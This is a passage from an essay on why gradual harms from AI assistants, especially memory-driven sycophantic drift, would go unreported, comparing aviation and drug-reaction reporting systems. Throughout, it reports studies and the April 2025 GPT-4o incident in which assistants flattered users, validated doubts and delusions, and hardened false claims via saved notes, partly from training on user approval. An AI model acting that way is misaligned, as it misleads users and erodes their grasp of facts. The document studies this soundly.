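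CHIRP accepts reports of undesirable trends as well as single events, and fatigue has long been one of its most common subjects. In one report published in 2026, a crew member at a large British airline described a roster of ten trips with only two days off between them and called the pattern unsustainable. Other flight crew at the airline had complained too. The airline increased the days off after certain routes, and CHIRP judged that this addressed the crew's main concerns.

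Fatigue is a better precedent for AI than the chart error because it builds up slowly and differs from person to person. The crew could recognise it because they knew how tired they normally felt, and their rosters recorded their trips and rest days. Conversation logs could give an AI user a similar record, if the user had some reason to look back at them.

### More reports, fewer reports

As with drug reports, counts cannot show how often something happens, because people choose what to send. Both a rise and a fall in reports can look like good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* covers NASA's favourable reading of a surge in reports in 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a similar voluntary programme for American operators, and its monthly reports dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet,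 reported that the foundation's possible reasons included better safety and fewer employees taking part.

CHIRP has the same difficulty. Its reports from commercial flight crew fell from 98 in 2023–24 to 52 in 2024–25, and it said it would investigate whether the drop was worrying or reassuring. Reports had also been unusually scarce the previous winter, and CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) mentions pay negotiations at several airlines, during which people tend to hold back reports until they know the outcome. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) reasonably concludes that its data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot measure how much the risk has changed.

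Once NASA has removed a reporter's identity by returning the identification strip, it cannot ask the reporter what happened next or tell whether two reports a year apart came from the same person. This hardly matters for a faulty chart, but it would prevent anyone from tracing how an AI assistant's behaviour towards one user had changed. CHIRP keeps contact details until a case closes, which is a better model for AI assistants, and a case about a harm that develops slowly might have to stay open for a year.

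Conversations are also much harder to anonymise than flights. An analyst can describe a misread clearance without revealing anything about the pilot's life, but if the sister, the colleague and the bank account are removed from the man's conversations, little remains to show what the assistant was agreeing with. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough cases. That would protect privacy, but analysts would lose the detail they need to recognise a new kind of harm. The paper also suggests varying the detail depending on who will see the report. An independent body could therefore read the full account and publish only the categories, with the month of use in place of the date.

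### Who could do for AI what pilots do for aviation?

Pilots train for years, know how a normal flight should go, and gain legal protection by reporting. Most people who use an AI assistant have no such training, and legal protection doesn't benefit them because they have broken no rule. Existing AI databases offer no other incentive to report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public ones, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, and lists the incentive for reporting to each as "None".

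Some people who work around AI products are in a position more like a pilot's. An engineer at an AI company may know how the assistant behaves towards new users and notice that it contradicts long-standing users less. Moderators who review flagged conversations can read the exchanges, and those who see hundreds of them know roughly what is ordinary. Both risk their jobs by telling an outsider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many whistleblower laws protect people only when they report a breach of the law, although a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law. An assistant that grows too agreeable may well be legal, so protection for these workers would have to cover risks reported in good faith. It would also have to include contractors, whom such laws may leave out.

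Clinicians and teachers see how AI assistants affect people. A psychiatrist can compare a patient's beliefs with those of patients who have never used an assistant. A teacher who has read a pupil's essays since autumn may notice by spring that the pupil no longer reaches a conclusion without asking the assistant. Both would need clear permission to report such observations without naming the patient or pupil. If they had recommended the assistant, they would also need something like the FAA's waiver, because the report would expose their own mistake.

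None of these groups sees as much as a pilot does. The engineer sees averages, the moderator sees a few conversations, and the psychiatrist sees the patient but not the conversations, which are on a phone at home. I still expect their reports would be more useful than a much larger number from untrained users, especially if the body receiving them could call the reporters back and ask the provider for the information they lacked. That body should be separate from both the provider and the regulator, as NASA is from airlines and the FAA. It would be harder to staff than ASRS because consumer AI assistants are too new to have produced many retired experts.

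Companies might want protection too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to underreporting, and cites the European Union's aviation rules as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without being punitive for those who report. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identities, and apply a "just culture", which spares people punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. Keeping trade secrets confidential seems reasonable, but waiving penalties for the company itself would be a mistake. Unlike a pilot, who gains nothing by misreading a clearance again, a provider may earn more from an assistant that agrees with its users.

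The man's sister has no licence or job to lose, but she may fear that he will find out she reported him. CHIRP's rule that it passes nothing on without the reporter's agreement would help her. It would not settle whether anyone may read his conversations, because that requires his permission and he does not think anything is wrong.

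## How AI products change as they adapt to one user

An AI assistant's replies to one person can change in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. Someone with permission to read the man's conversations would still need to know which kind of change had happened. In the table below, "weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training and which determine how it responds.

| Route | What the product stores | What changes in its replies | Who can see it | How to undo it |
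|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The text of the current chat | Each reply depends on everything earlier in the chat | The user, by scrolling up | Start a new chat |
| Written memory | Notes or a profile about the user | New chats begin with assumptions about the user | The user, sometimes only as a summary | Edit or delete the notes |
| Retrieval | Past chats, files or emails | Old material affects a reply when the software finds it relevant | The user, if the product shows its sources | Delete the source or switch retrieval off |
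| Individual training | A version of the weights for one user | The model's general tendencies towards that user | Nobody directly; testers can only compare replies | Discard that version |
| Provider update | A new model or new standing instructions | Replies to everyone | The provider; users may get a short notice | Only the provider can reverse it |

### Where the change is stored

Conversation history, written memory and retrieval leave the model itself alone. They change its **context**, the text it reads before it writes a reply.

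A new chat clears the conversation history, but a single chat can run for a long time. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of 23 models in long coding sessions, found that some drifted substantially from their usual manner, a few of them almost immediately, while one hardly changed. When a chat gets too long, software condenses the older part into a summary, but *ContextEcho* found that on average this did almost nothing to reset the drift.

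Written memory carries over from one chat to the next. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember this". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the current system, in which a background process goes through many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. Claude adds notes during the chat and files them by topic, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

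Notes can also reinforce themselves. The assistant writes a note after one chat, the note affects its next replies, and the user's reaction to those replies leads to another note. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary conversations, with nobody trying to manipulate the assistant, could gradually make its saved defaults less safe.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health or beliefs. But it does save communication preferences, and it could easily mistake "dislikes having his account questioned" for one.

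Products differ in how much of their memory they show users. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers about a user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says its memory summary may omit details, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Chats shared by link don't show those sources at all. If the man had used ChatGPT and sent his sister a link to the August conversation, she would have seen the letter but not the notes used to write it.

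In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the notes that came from it. Users can destroy evidence by deleting the notes themselves. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history, but Claude does not log members' edits to their own memory on company accounts. If the man tidied his notes in September and his sister reported the problem in December, it might be impossible to find out what they had contained in May.

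Retrieval is more intermittent because the software searches old material only when that material seems relevant. Claude shows each search as a step in the chat. A tester who asked the man's assistant for a soup recipe might see nothing unusual, but asking about his former colleague could lead the assistant to retrieve months of accusations.

Individual training would be the hardest to inspect, since nobody can read a model's weights to find out what it has learned about a person. It may also be popular. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users preferred models trained further on their preferences to models that only read information about them. OpenAI and Anthropic describe memory and retrieval for their consumer assistants, rather than individual training. OpenAI may also train on personal users' chats if they leave a setting on, but this changes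 the model that everyone shares.

### What two weeks of chats did to personal advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a person's own history changes the advice they get. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering a user too much. The researchers asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask an AI. The students made an average of 90 queries each, on about ten different days.

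The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models, with and without each student's context. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that the poster had. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no suggestion that the user had done something wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 81.5 per cent of the time.

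The models received either the student's chats or a **memory profile**, notes that a model had extracted from those chats. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
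| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in 30 per cent of answers, rising to about 75 per cent when it had a memory profile. For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information the model has about the person.

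Filling the context with computer-generated chats unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So for some models, part of the effect of a long history comes from the length of the text, not from adaptation to the user.

In a second experiment, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the student's chats made no difference overall. But when a model could guess the student's views accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

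The study's main limit for the question of slow drift is that it compared answers with and without context at one point in time. The researchers expect longer use to produce stronger mirroring, but they did not follow anyone for months to see whether agreement kept rising. The participants were students, the study covered only two weeks, and providers have since released newer models. The researchers also could not test the memory features of commercial products, so they built a simple version.

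### What happens when an assistant relies on its notes

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate memory systems in *OP-Bench*. They wrote 1,700 test questions about 20 users, based on long conversations between pairs of people, with one person in each pair recast as the assistant. The questions test for three kinds of over-personalisation: bringing up irrelevant personal details, repeating the same details, and sycophancy.

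Adding memory lowered the overall score of every model tested, by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Systems that built summaries or user profiles tended to do worse than those that used simple retrieval. More than half the questions concern repetition, which is mostly just annoying, so the sycophancy scores matter more here. When a question contained a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error was 81 out of 100 without memory and about 38 to 44 with memory.

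Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the software uses its notes. It retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention (how heavily a model weights each piece of text) as the user's question.

Writing the notes is another weak point. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than giving them the earlier chats did, and that the step of extracting notes caused much of the increase. This fits what Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles. A likely reason is that a note drops the surrounding conversation. The man's chats contained both his accusation and the assistant's early doubts about it, but a note might record only that a colleague is interfering with his bank account.

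*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models, including the recent GPT-6-Sol. In the first chat of each test, a simulated user made a doubtful claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only any notes the assistant had chosen to write, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. For example, one user insisted that throwing belongings away is never correct. When later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant advised cataloguing every item.

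When the assistant had saved the claim, the later answers relied on it in 68.1 per cent of runs, compared with 35.6 per cent when it had not. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

Comparing saved with unsaved claims isn't quite fair, because an assistant may be more likely to save a claim it already accepts. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate dropped to the level of runs with no saved note, which is good evidence that the notes themselves do harm. Editing a note afterwards helped less, cutting failures from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent in one of the two assistant programs they tested and from 37.9 to 31.6 per cent in the other.

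Newer models failed much less often. GPT-6-Sol failed in about 15 and 13 per cent of runs in the two programs, compared with about 71 and 53 per cent for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. An assistant that rarely fails may therefore fail repeatedly with a user whose false claim it has saved.

Memory does not explain all excessive agreement. When *PersistBench* (2026) switched memory off in five models, sycophancy fell substantially, but about 30 per cent of the answers still failed.

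### Studies that follow people over time

All these tests compare conditions or look at one later chat. Studies that follow real users are rarer and mostly measure how the users change.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI remembered previous sessions, another's had information from a survey, and a third's had neither. People in all three groups felt increasingly close to the AI and rated it increasingly competent and useful. Personalisation did not affect these trends, nor did it make people accept more impossible suggestions in a task designed to test overreliance.

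Memory made some differences, though not all in the same direction. The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster in the group whose AI remembered them, although they did not report opening up more. In the overreliance task, that group also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation. But they finished the study less likely to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots. They were also less inclined to take the AI's advice after the first session, but the AI had no memories to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may be the reason. These results all come from exploratory analyses and need repeating.

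The null results on closeness and overreliance are some reassurance about the first week of use. They are weaker evidence about a harm that takes eight months to develop. The researchers had also removed one possible cause of such a harm by instructing the AI not to intensify the emotional content of conversations, as it had sometimes done in a pilot.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, with 1,364 people over three weeks. Some talked to a sycophantic AI, some to a neutral or a challenging one, and some to none. People with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between conversations. A user's experience can change while the product stays the same, so researchers cannot measure drift in the product just by asking people whether it feels different.

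Usage figures may not show much either. In a 14-day study of a companion app, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that people rated its help slightly higher in the second week and wrote less to it, but used it about as often as in the first.

Studies with simulated users can cover a longer period. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) generates up to three months of conversations for each invented person, with nearly 2,000 sessions over the quarter, as their tastes and circumstances change. It tests whether an assistant remembers and forgets the right things. Researchers could use the same method to give an assistant the same moral dilemma every simulated week and see whether its answers become more lenient.

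These studies make a case like the man's plausible, since notes can make an assistant more agreeable and keep influencing it in later chats. But none of them tracks one assistant's replies to the same real people over many months, and it remains unknown how often agreement builds up steadily over months of ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Provider updates are much easier to notice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Complaints spread quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions.

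By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI says it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model in training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update.

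Because everyone's assistant changed at once, users could compare its replies with the previous week's and with other people's. OpenAI could also restore the previous version. Doing so would not have helped the man, because the notes about him would have remained.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). In its longer account, OpenAI added that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The 2026 tests of memory systems give more reason for concern than OpenAI had then.

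Investigators could also mistake a provider update for slow drift. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the developer interface in August and again in October. The model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in August, and about the reverse in October. Someone investigating one user's history would therefore need the dates of updates as well as the user's notes. OpenAI publishes a changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, but the company admitted that its notes on the April update lacked enough information.

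### When adaptation is harmful

Most adaptation is useful. *Dreaming* gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT explains which parts have to be compatible, but with memory of the photographer's camera and flash units, it recommends a part that fits them. The photographer would presumably approve, and would also be better off.

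However, users can like an AI without benefiting from it. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best. But in the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and they did not spend less time with other people. Still, someone choosing an AI after a short conversation could hardly foresee this effect.

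A product that drifts slowly may also change the person whose approval we are asking for. In January the man might well have objected to an assistant that treated his suspicions as fact, but by August he approves of it. If we judged assistants by his approval, one that convinced him completely would look better than one that left him with some doubts.

Whether a change counts as wanted adaptation or harmful drift should therefore depend on whether it leaves the user better or worse off, including in their health, relationships and grasp of the facts. One way to apply this test is to ask what the man would have said in January if someone had shown him the August replies and told him that the accusation was false.

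This means that someone else may have to judge what is good for the user, which is uncomfortable. A provider could use the same reasoning to overrule adults who want a warmer or blunter assistant. The user's approval should normally settle matters such as tone, length or diet. It should count for much less when the assistant has stopped correcting a false belief or has left out a warning, because the user then lacks the information needed to object.

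The same note can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. "Prefers short answers" may improve a recipe, but it could hurt someone if it led the assistant to answer a question about a painkiller without mentioning an interaction with their other medicine. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about mirroring a user's perspective, which may help with personal advice but be inappropriate in a discussion of politics. A reviewer would therefore need to read both the note and the replies it influenced.

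Complaints can also mislead, because users may report an assistant for behaving well. If the assistant had kept suggesting in May that the man ring his bank, he might have reported it for being argumentative. A provider that treated every such report as a fault would train its assistant to agree, much as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings.

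## Why most harms go unreported, and why gradual ones are harder to report

Only a small share of harms lead to a recorded complaint. The best measurements of this are for medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries, which produced 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94 per cent, and the middle half ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

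### Why 94 per cent is not a constant

To measure underreporting, researchers need a more thorough count of the same reactions. They might read the notes of every patient on a ward, or telephone everyone who has started a drug, and then check which of the reactions they found had also reached the reporting system. If they found 200 reactions and the system had received reports of 12, the underreporting rate would be:

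1 − (12 ÷ 200) = 94 per cent

Estimates of underreporting depend on how hard researchers look and what they count. A researcher who phones patients and asks about every sore eye will hear of many mild reactions that nobody would think of reporting, and will find a higher rate of underreporting than one searching for liver failure. Even a thorough count leaves out harms that neither patients nor doctors have recognised. If a researcher had phoned the man with the AI assistant in June and asked whether it had caused him any problems, he would have said no. His case would then be missing from both the count of harms and the count of reports, and underreporting would look lower than it was.

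Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in under-reporting between general practice and hospitals overall, but severity made some difference. In five of the general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. In 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85 per cent.

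The number of reactions behind each report depends heavily on the underreporting rate. At a rate of 82 per cent, 100 reports represent about 560 reactions, and at 98 per cent they represent 5,000. Multiplying every count of reports by about 17, the factor implied by a rate of 94 per cent, would therefore be unreliable.

Reporting rates can differ even more for similar reactions. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. The national programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of these cases. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. A hospital with researchers interested in these reactions probably reports more of them than most hospitals do.

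### Newer measurements

Under-reporting persists even where the law requires reports. Swiss health professionals must report serious drug reactions, but *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* cites studies in which they had reported only 3 to 12 per cent of the hospital admissions and readmissions caused by drug reactions.

For *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024) read 500 randomly chosen patient records from a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. They found 302 serious adverse events and no evidence that staff had reported any of them to the regulator, Health Canada, although reporting became compulsory for hospitals in December 2019.

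That zero is weaker evidence of underreporting than it may seem. The definition covers any unwanted medical event in a patient who has had a drug, unless someone has shown another cause, and patients in a heart hospital often have heart trouble regardless of the drugs they take. The sample was also too small to show whether the law helped. After the law took effect, the hospital filed 76 reports from about 32,000 stays, or one for every 420. At that rate, the 250 records from 2020 and 2021 would contain fewer than one reported event on average.

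Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared spontaneous reports with telephone calls to patients as ways of learning about reactions to eye drops that their employer makes. For a glaucoma drug, the company received spontaneous reports of 75 reactions from about 195 million daily doses sold. Callers who telephoned 246 patients in Peru over 60 days heard of 94 reactions. Per dose, spontaneous reporting picked up about one reaction for every 17,000 found by telephone. Some of that gap comes from the method, since patients do not use every dose sold and will mention minor stinging when asked.

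The kinds of reaction in each set are more informative. All 94 reactions from the telephone calls were mild, compared with 68 per cent of the spontaneously reported ones. Eye irritation made up 81 per cent of the reactions from the calls but only 25 per cent of those reported spontaneously. Reactions missing from the product's label made up 3 per cent of those from the calls and 25 per cent of those reported spontaneously. People were therefore more likely to report reactions that were severe or surprising. This suits a drug regulator, which already knows that eye drops can cause irritation, but it makes spontaneous reporting a poor way to detect slow behavioural drift, where each reply seems mild and much like the one before.

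### Reasons for staying silent

In 1976 the British doctor William Inman described the attitudes that stop doctors reporting adverse drug reactions as "deadly sins", and researchers still sort the reasons under his headings. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of clinicians. "Ignorance", which includes not recognising a reaction or not knowing what to report, came up in 86.2 per cent of the studies, and "lethargy", which includes lack of time as well as procrastination, in 84.6 per cent. In the studies that mentioned each reason, an average of 38 per cent of respondents gave ignorance and 33 per cent gave lethargy. Little had changed since the group's previous review in 2009.

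Clinicians also worry about the consequences of reporting. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2016. Gaps in knowledge or training appeared in all of them, fear of blame or legal trouble in 30, lack of time in 21 and lack of feedback after reporting in 18. Clinicians in poorer countries more often had trouble finding a form or a working website.

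The reasons most relevant to gradual harm come from a survey of physicians that Aung and colleagues cite. About 76 per cent said they had not reported a reaction because it was already well known, 71 per cent because it was too trivial and 66 per cent because they were unsure of the cause. A doctor who saw the man in May could have had the last two reasons, because a patient finding his assistant supportive sounds trivial and false beliefs have many possible causes.

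Less is known about patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) found only 13 studies for their review, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. Ten of them mentioned ignorance, including not knowing that patients could report, which affected 11 to 73 per cent of patients, depending on the study. In six studies, patients believed that only safe drugs reach the market or that the serious reactions are already known. Some patients saw no reason to report because they had stopped taking the medicine or had recovered. Better-educated people were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education, so reports may underrepresent people with less schooling.

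### What has raised reporting

Training increases reporting, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* pools five randomised trials in which training raised the odds of reporting by a factor of 4.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). The factor was 6.3 for workshops and 2.6 for telephone-based training, though the telephone result could be due to chance. The size of the effect varied widely between trials. Even if training raised reporting nearly fivefold from 6 per cent, more than 70 per cent of reactions would still go unreported.

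The gains also tend to fade. In a trial described in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, one medical centre received posters, lectures, online teaching and reminders, while two others did not. Reporting at the first centre rose to about 74 times the level at the other two, then gradually declined. The ratio was so large partly because people reported so little without the campaign.

Making a report easier to send may help too. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel, 2026) describes a Saudi hospital whose pharmacy put QR codes linking to an electronic reporting form on about 6,000 dispensed medicines a month. The hospital also trained its staff and ran a public campaign. Reports rose from 11 in the four months before these changes to 156 in the four months after, and patients and the public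 sent a third of the new ones. The study had no comparison hospital and the hospital made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much the codes contributed. It also cannot show whether the rise will last.

An AI provider could easily copy the QR code by putting a report button in every conversation. That would help someone who already thinks the assistant has harmed them, but the man would have seen the button every day and had no reason to press it.

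### What users of mental health apps expect they would do

The MHRA, which runs the Yellow Card scheme, commissioned a study of how people might recognise and report harm from digital mental health tools, such as apps for meditation, mood tracking or therapy exercises. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, describe what the research firm Woodnewton learned from 200 participants. Woodnewton held 24 focus groups with 131 adults who used such tools or might use them, 93 of whom had a diagnosed mental health condition. It held six more with 39 people aged 13 to 17, and interviewed 30 professionals, including GPs, therapists, social workers and school staff.

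Most participants saw the apps as low-risk and worried far more about social media. If an app seemed to be doing harm, they would delete it and tell nobody. When the moderators described a fitness app whose wrong advice had caused a serious back injury, many said they would simply stop using it, because they would assume they had misused it or been foolish to rely on it.

Most users said they would not report a harm even if they suspected one. They expected a report to make no difference, or thought making one would be too hard while they were unwell. They also said they would not know how, although elsewhere in the study participants were confident they could find out if they wanted to. The main exception was when a professional had recommended the app. Users would probably tell that person, especially if they were already seeing them regularly. Young people were less inclined than adults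 to delete an app to escape harm, and some who had deleted one had reinstalled it. They thought they might tell a teacher but were extremely unlikely to use a separate reporting website.

Few of the adults had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. In an earlier Woodnewton survey, 14 per cent of the public felt they knew at least a little about it. Most of the health professionals knew the scheme, but none thought of it unprompted as a place to report an app. One GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems."

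Participants expected people to find it very hard to recognise harm in themselves. Moods rise and fall for many reasons, and people often combine an app with medication, therapy or both, so they might not know what to blame. Participants worried that an app could become addictive or displace human relationships without the user noticing. Some were also concerned that AI that learns from its users might amplify a person's negative beliefs and repeat them back, and that the person would be unlikely to see this clearly enough to report it. A mental health nurse had a similar worry about patients with psychosis: "It could play into their delusions and make things worse."

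To make reporting easier, participants wanted apps to explain possible harms at first use and then check in from time to time with a simple question about how things were going. If a user said things were going very badly, the app could ask about harm and link to the Yellow Card scheme. Participants also wanted a single route for praise and complaints, so that users would not have to decide first whether their experience counted as harm. Many favoured sending this feedback to the developer first. That would be quick, but an independent body would see only what the developer passed on, and makers of medical devices have not always passed on enough.

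These proposals would suit disappointed or distressed users. But in August the man would have answered a check-in with enthusiasm, so a well-designed check-in would need to cover more than satisfaction.

Humphreys and colleagues warn that their qualitative study cannot show what percentage of the population holds a view. It recorded what people believed and expected to do, which may differ from what they would do after a real injury. Most of the tools discussed were simpler than an assistant with a long memory. The concern about feedback loops is therefore a plausible opinion from people with relevant experience, but the study did not measure whether users affected by them complain less.

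### Multiplying the four stages

Humphreys and colleagues organised their research around four things that have to happen before someone reports a harm. The person must understand that the product can cause harm, recognise that it may be harming them, know that a reporting route exists, and feel confident and motivated enough to use it. As with the simpler three-step version, multiplying the probabilities gives the reporting fraction:

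reporting fraction = P(knows harm is possible) × P(recognises it) × P(knows where to report) × P(reports)

The study gives no values for these, so the following ones are invented. Suppose an assistant gives people bad advice about a medicine and they fall ill that evening. A fifth of them know that such products can cause harm, 30 per cent of those recognise what has happened, a fifth of those know where to report it, and half of those do so:

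0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

Of 1,000 people harmed, 200 get past the first stage, 60 recognise the harm, 12 know where to report it and 6 send a report.

Slow drift would mainly make harm harder to recognise, because the harm doesn't happen at a single moment. It might also make people a little less willing to report, since they would have no clear event to describe. It would hardly affect whether they know where to report. The table compares the two cases, and its last column shows what would happen if everyone who recognised the drift knew where to report it and did so.

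| Stage | Sudden harm | Slow drift | Slow drift with perfect reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows harm is possible | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recognises it | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Knows where to report | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reports | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reporting fraction | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

With these numbers, the best possible publicity and the easiest possible form would only raise the reporting rate for slow drift to the rate that sudden harm reaches without those improvements. The real probabilities could be quite different, but improving the last two stages still could not raise the reporting fraction above the share of people who recognise the harm.

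Most measures that have raised drug reporting work on those last two stages. Training clinicians to recognise reactions and telling users what to look for are exceptions. A warning that an assistant may come to agree with its user too readily could raise the first two probabilities. It would work better early on, while the user still doubts some of what the assistant tells them.

### When the harm itself reduces reporting

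A low reporting fraction delays the discovery of a harm but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the fraction is the same for two products, the one that causes ten times as much harm will receive about ten times as many reports. If the fraction stays the same over time, a doubling of harm will double the reports. The US vaccine database received reports of only some of the bowel blockages that followed RotaShield, but 15 reports were enough to raise the alarm.

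Report totals can mislead when the fraction of harms reported varies with the type of harm. Suppose one assistant suddenly harms 1,000 users and another slowly harms 10,000. With the reporting fractions in the table, the first would receive about six reports and the second about five. Anyone comparing the totals would first investigate the product that harmed fewer users, and collecting more reports in the same proportions would make them more confident in that mistake.

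Reports about a product can fall over time even as it harms more people. If the number of users harmed doubles while the fraction who report falls by two-thirds, reports fall by a third. An assistant that became steadily more flattering could produce this pattern, since the users it affected most would also be the most pleased with it. The provider would see complaints decline and might reasonably conclude that the product was improving.

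It is still uncertain whether flattered users complain less. Some participants in the Woodnewton study feared that users would be unlikely to report that an AI had amplified their negative beliefs, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic AI. Neither finding measures how often users complain. But the possibility is serious enough that a provider should not treat a low complaint rate as evidence of safety unless it has also looked for harm among users who did not complain.

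Selective reporting can be useful. Familiar stinging from the eye drops often went unreported, so severe and unexpected reactions made up a higher share of the reports. But with a flattering assistant, selective reporting would leave out the people whose judgement the product had affected most.

### Reports from relatives and clinicians

Other people may notice effects of an app that its user misses. Participants in the Woodnewton study thought that relatives and health professionals could judge these effects more objectively, and they trusted professionals much more than themselves. Some suggested that an app could encourage its user to invite a friend or relative to help judge whether it was doing any good. This would be easiest to arrange at the start, before the user had any reason to feel accused.

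A relative has to pass through the same four stages. Suppose that the relatives of people affected by slow drift are five times as likely as the users themselves to recognise it, and otherwise have the same chances as in the example of sudden harm:

0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

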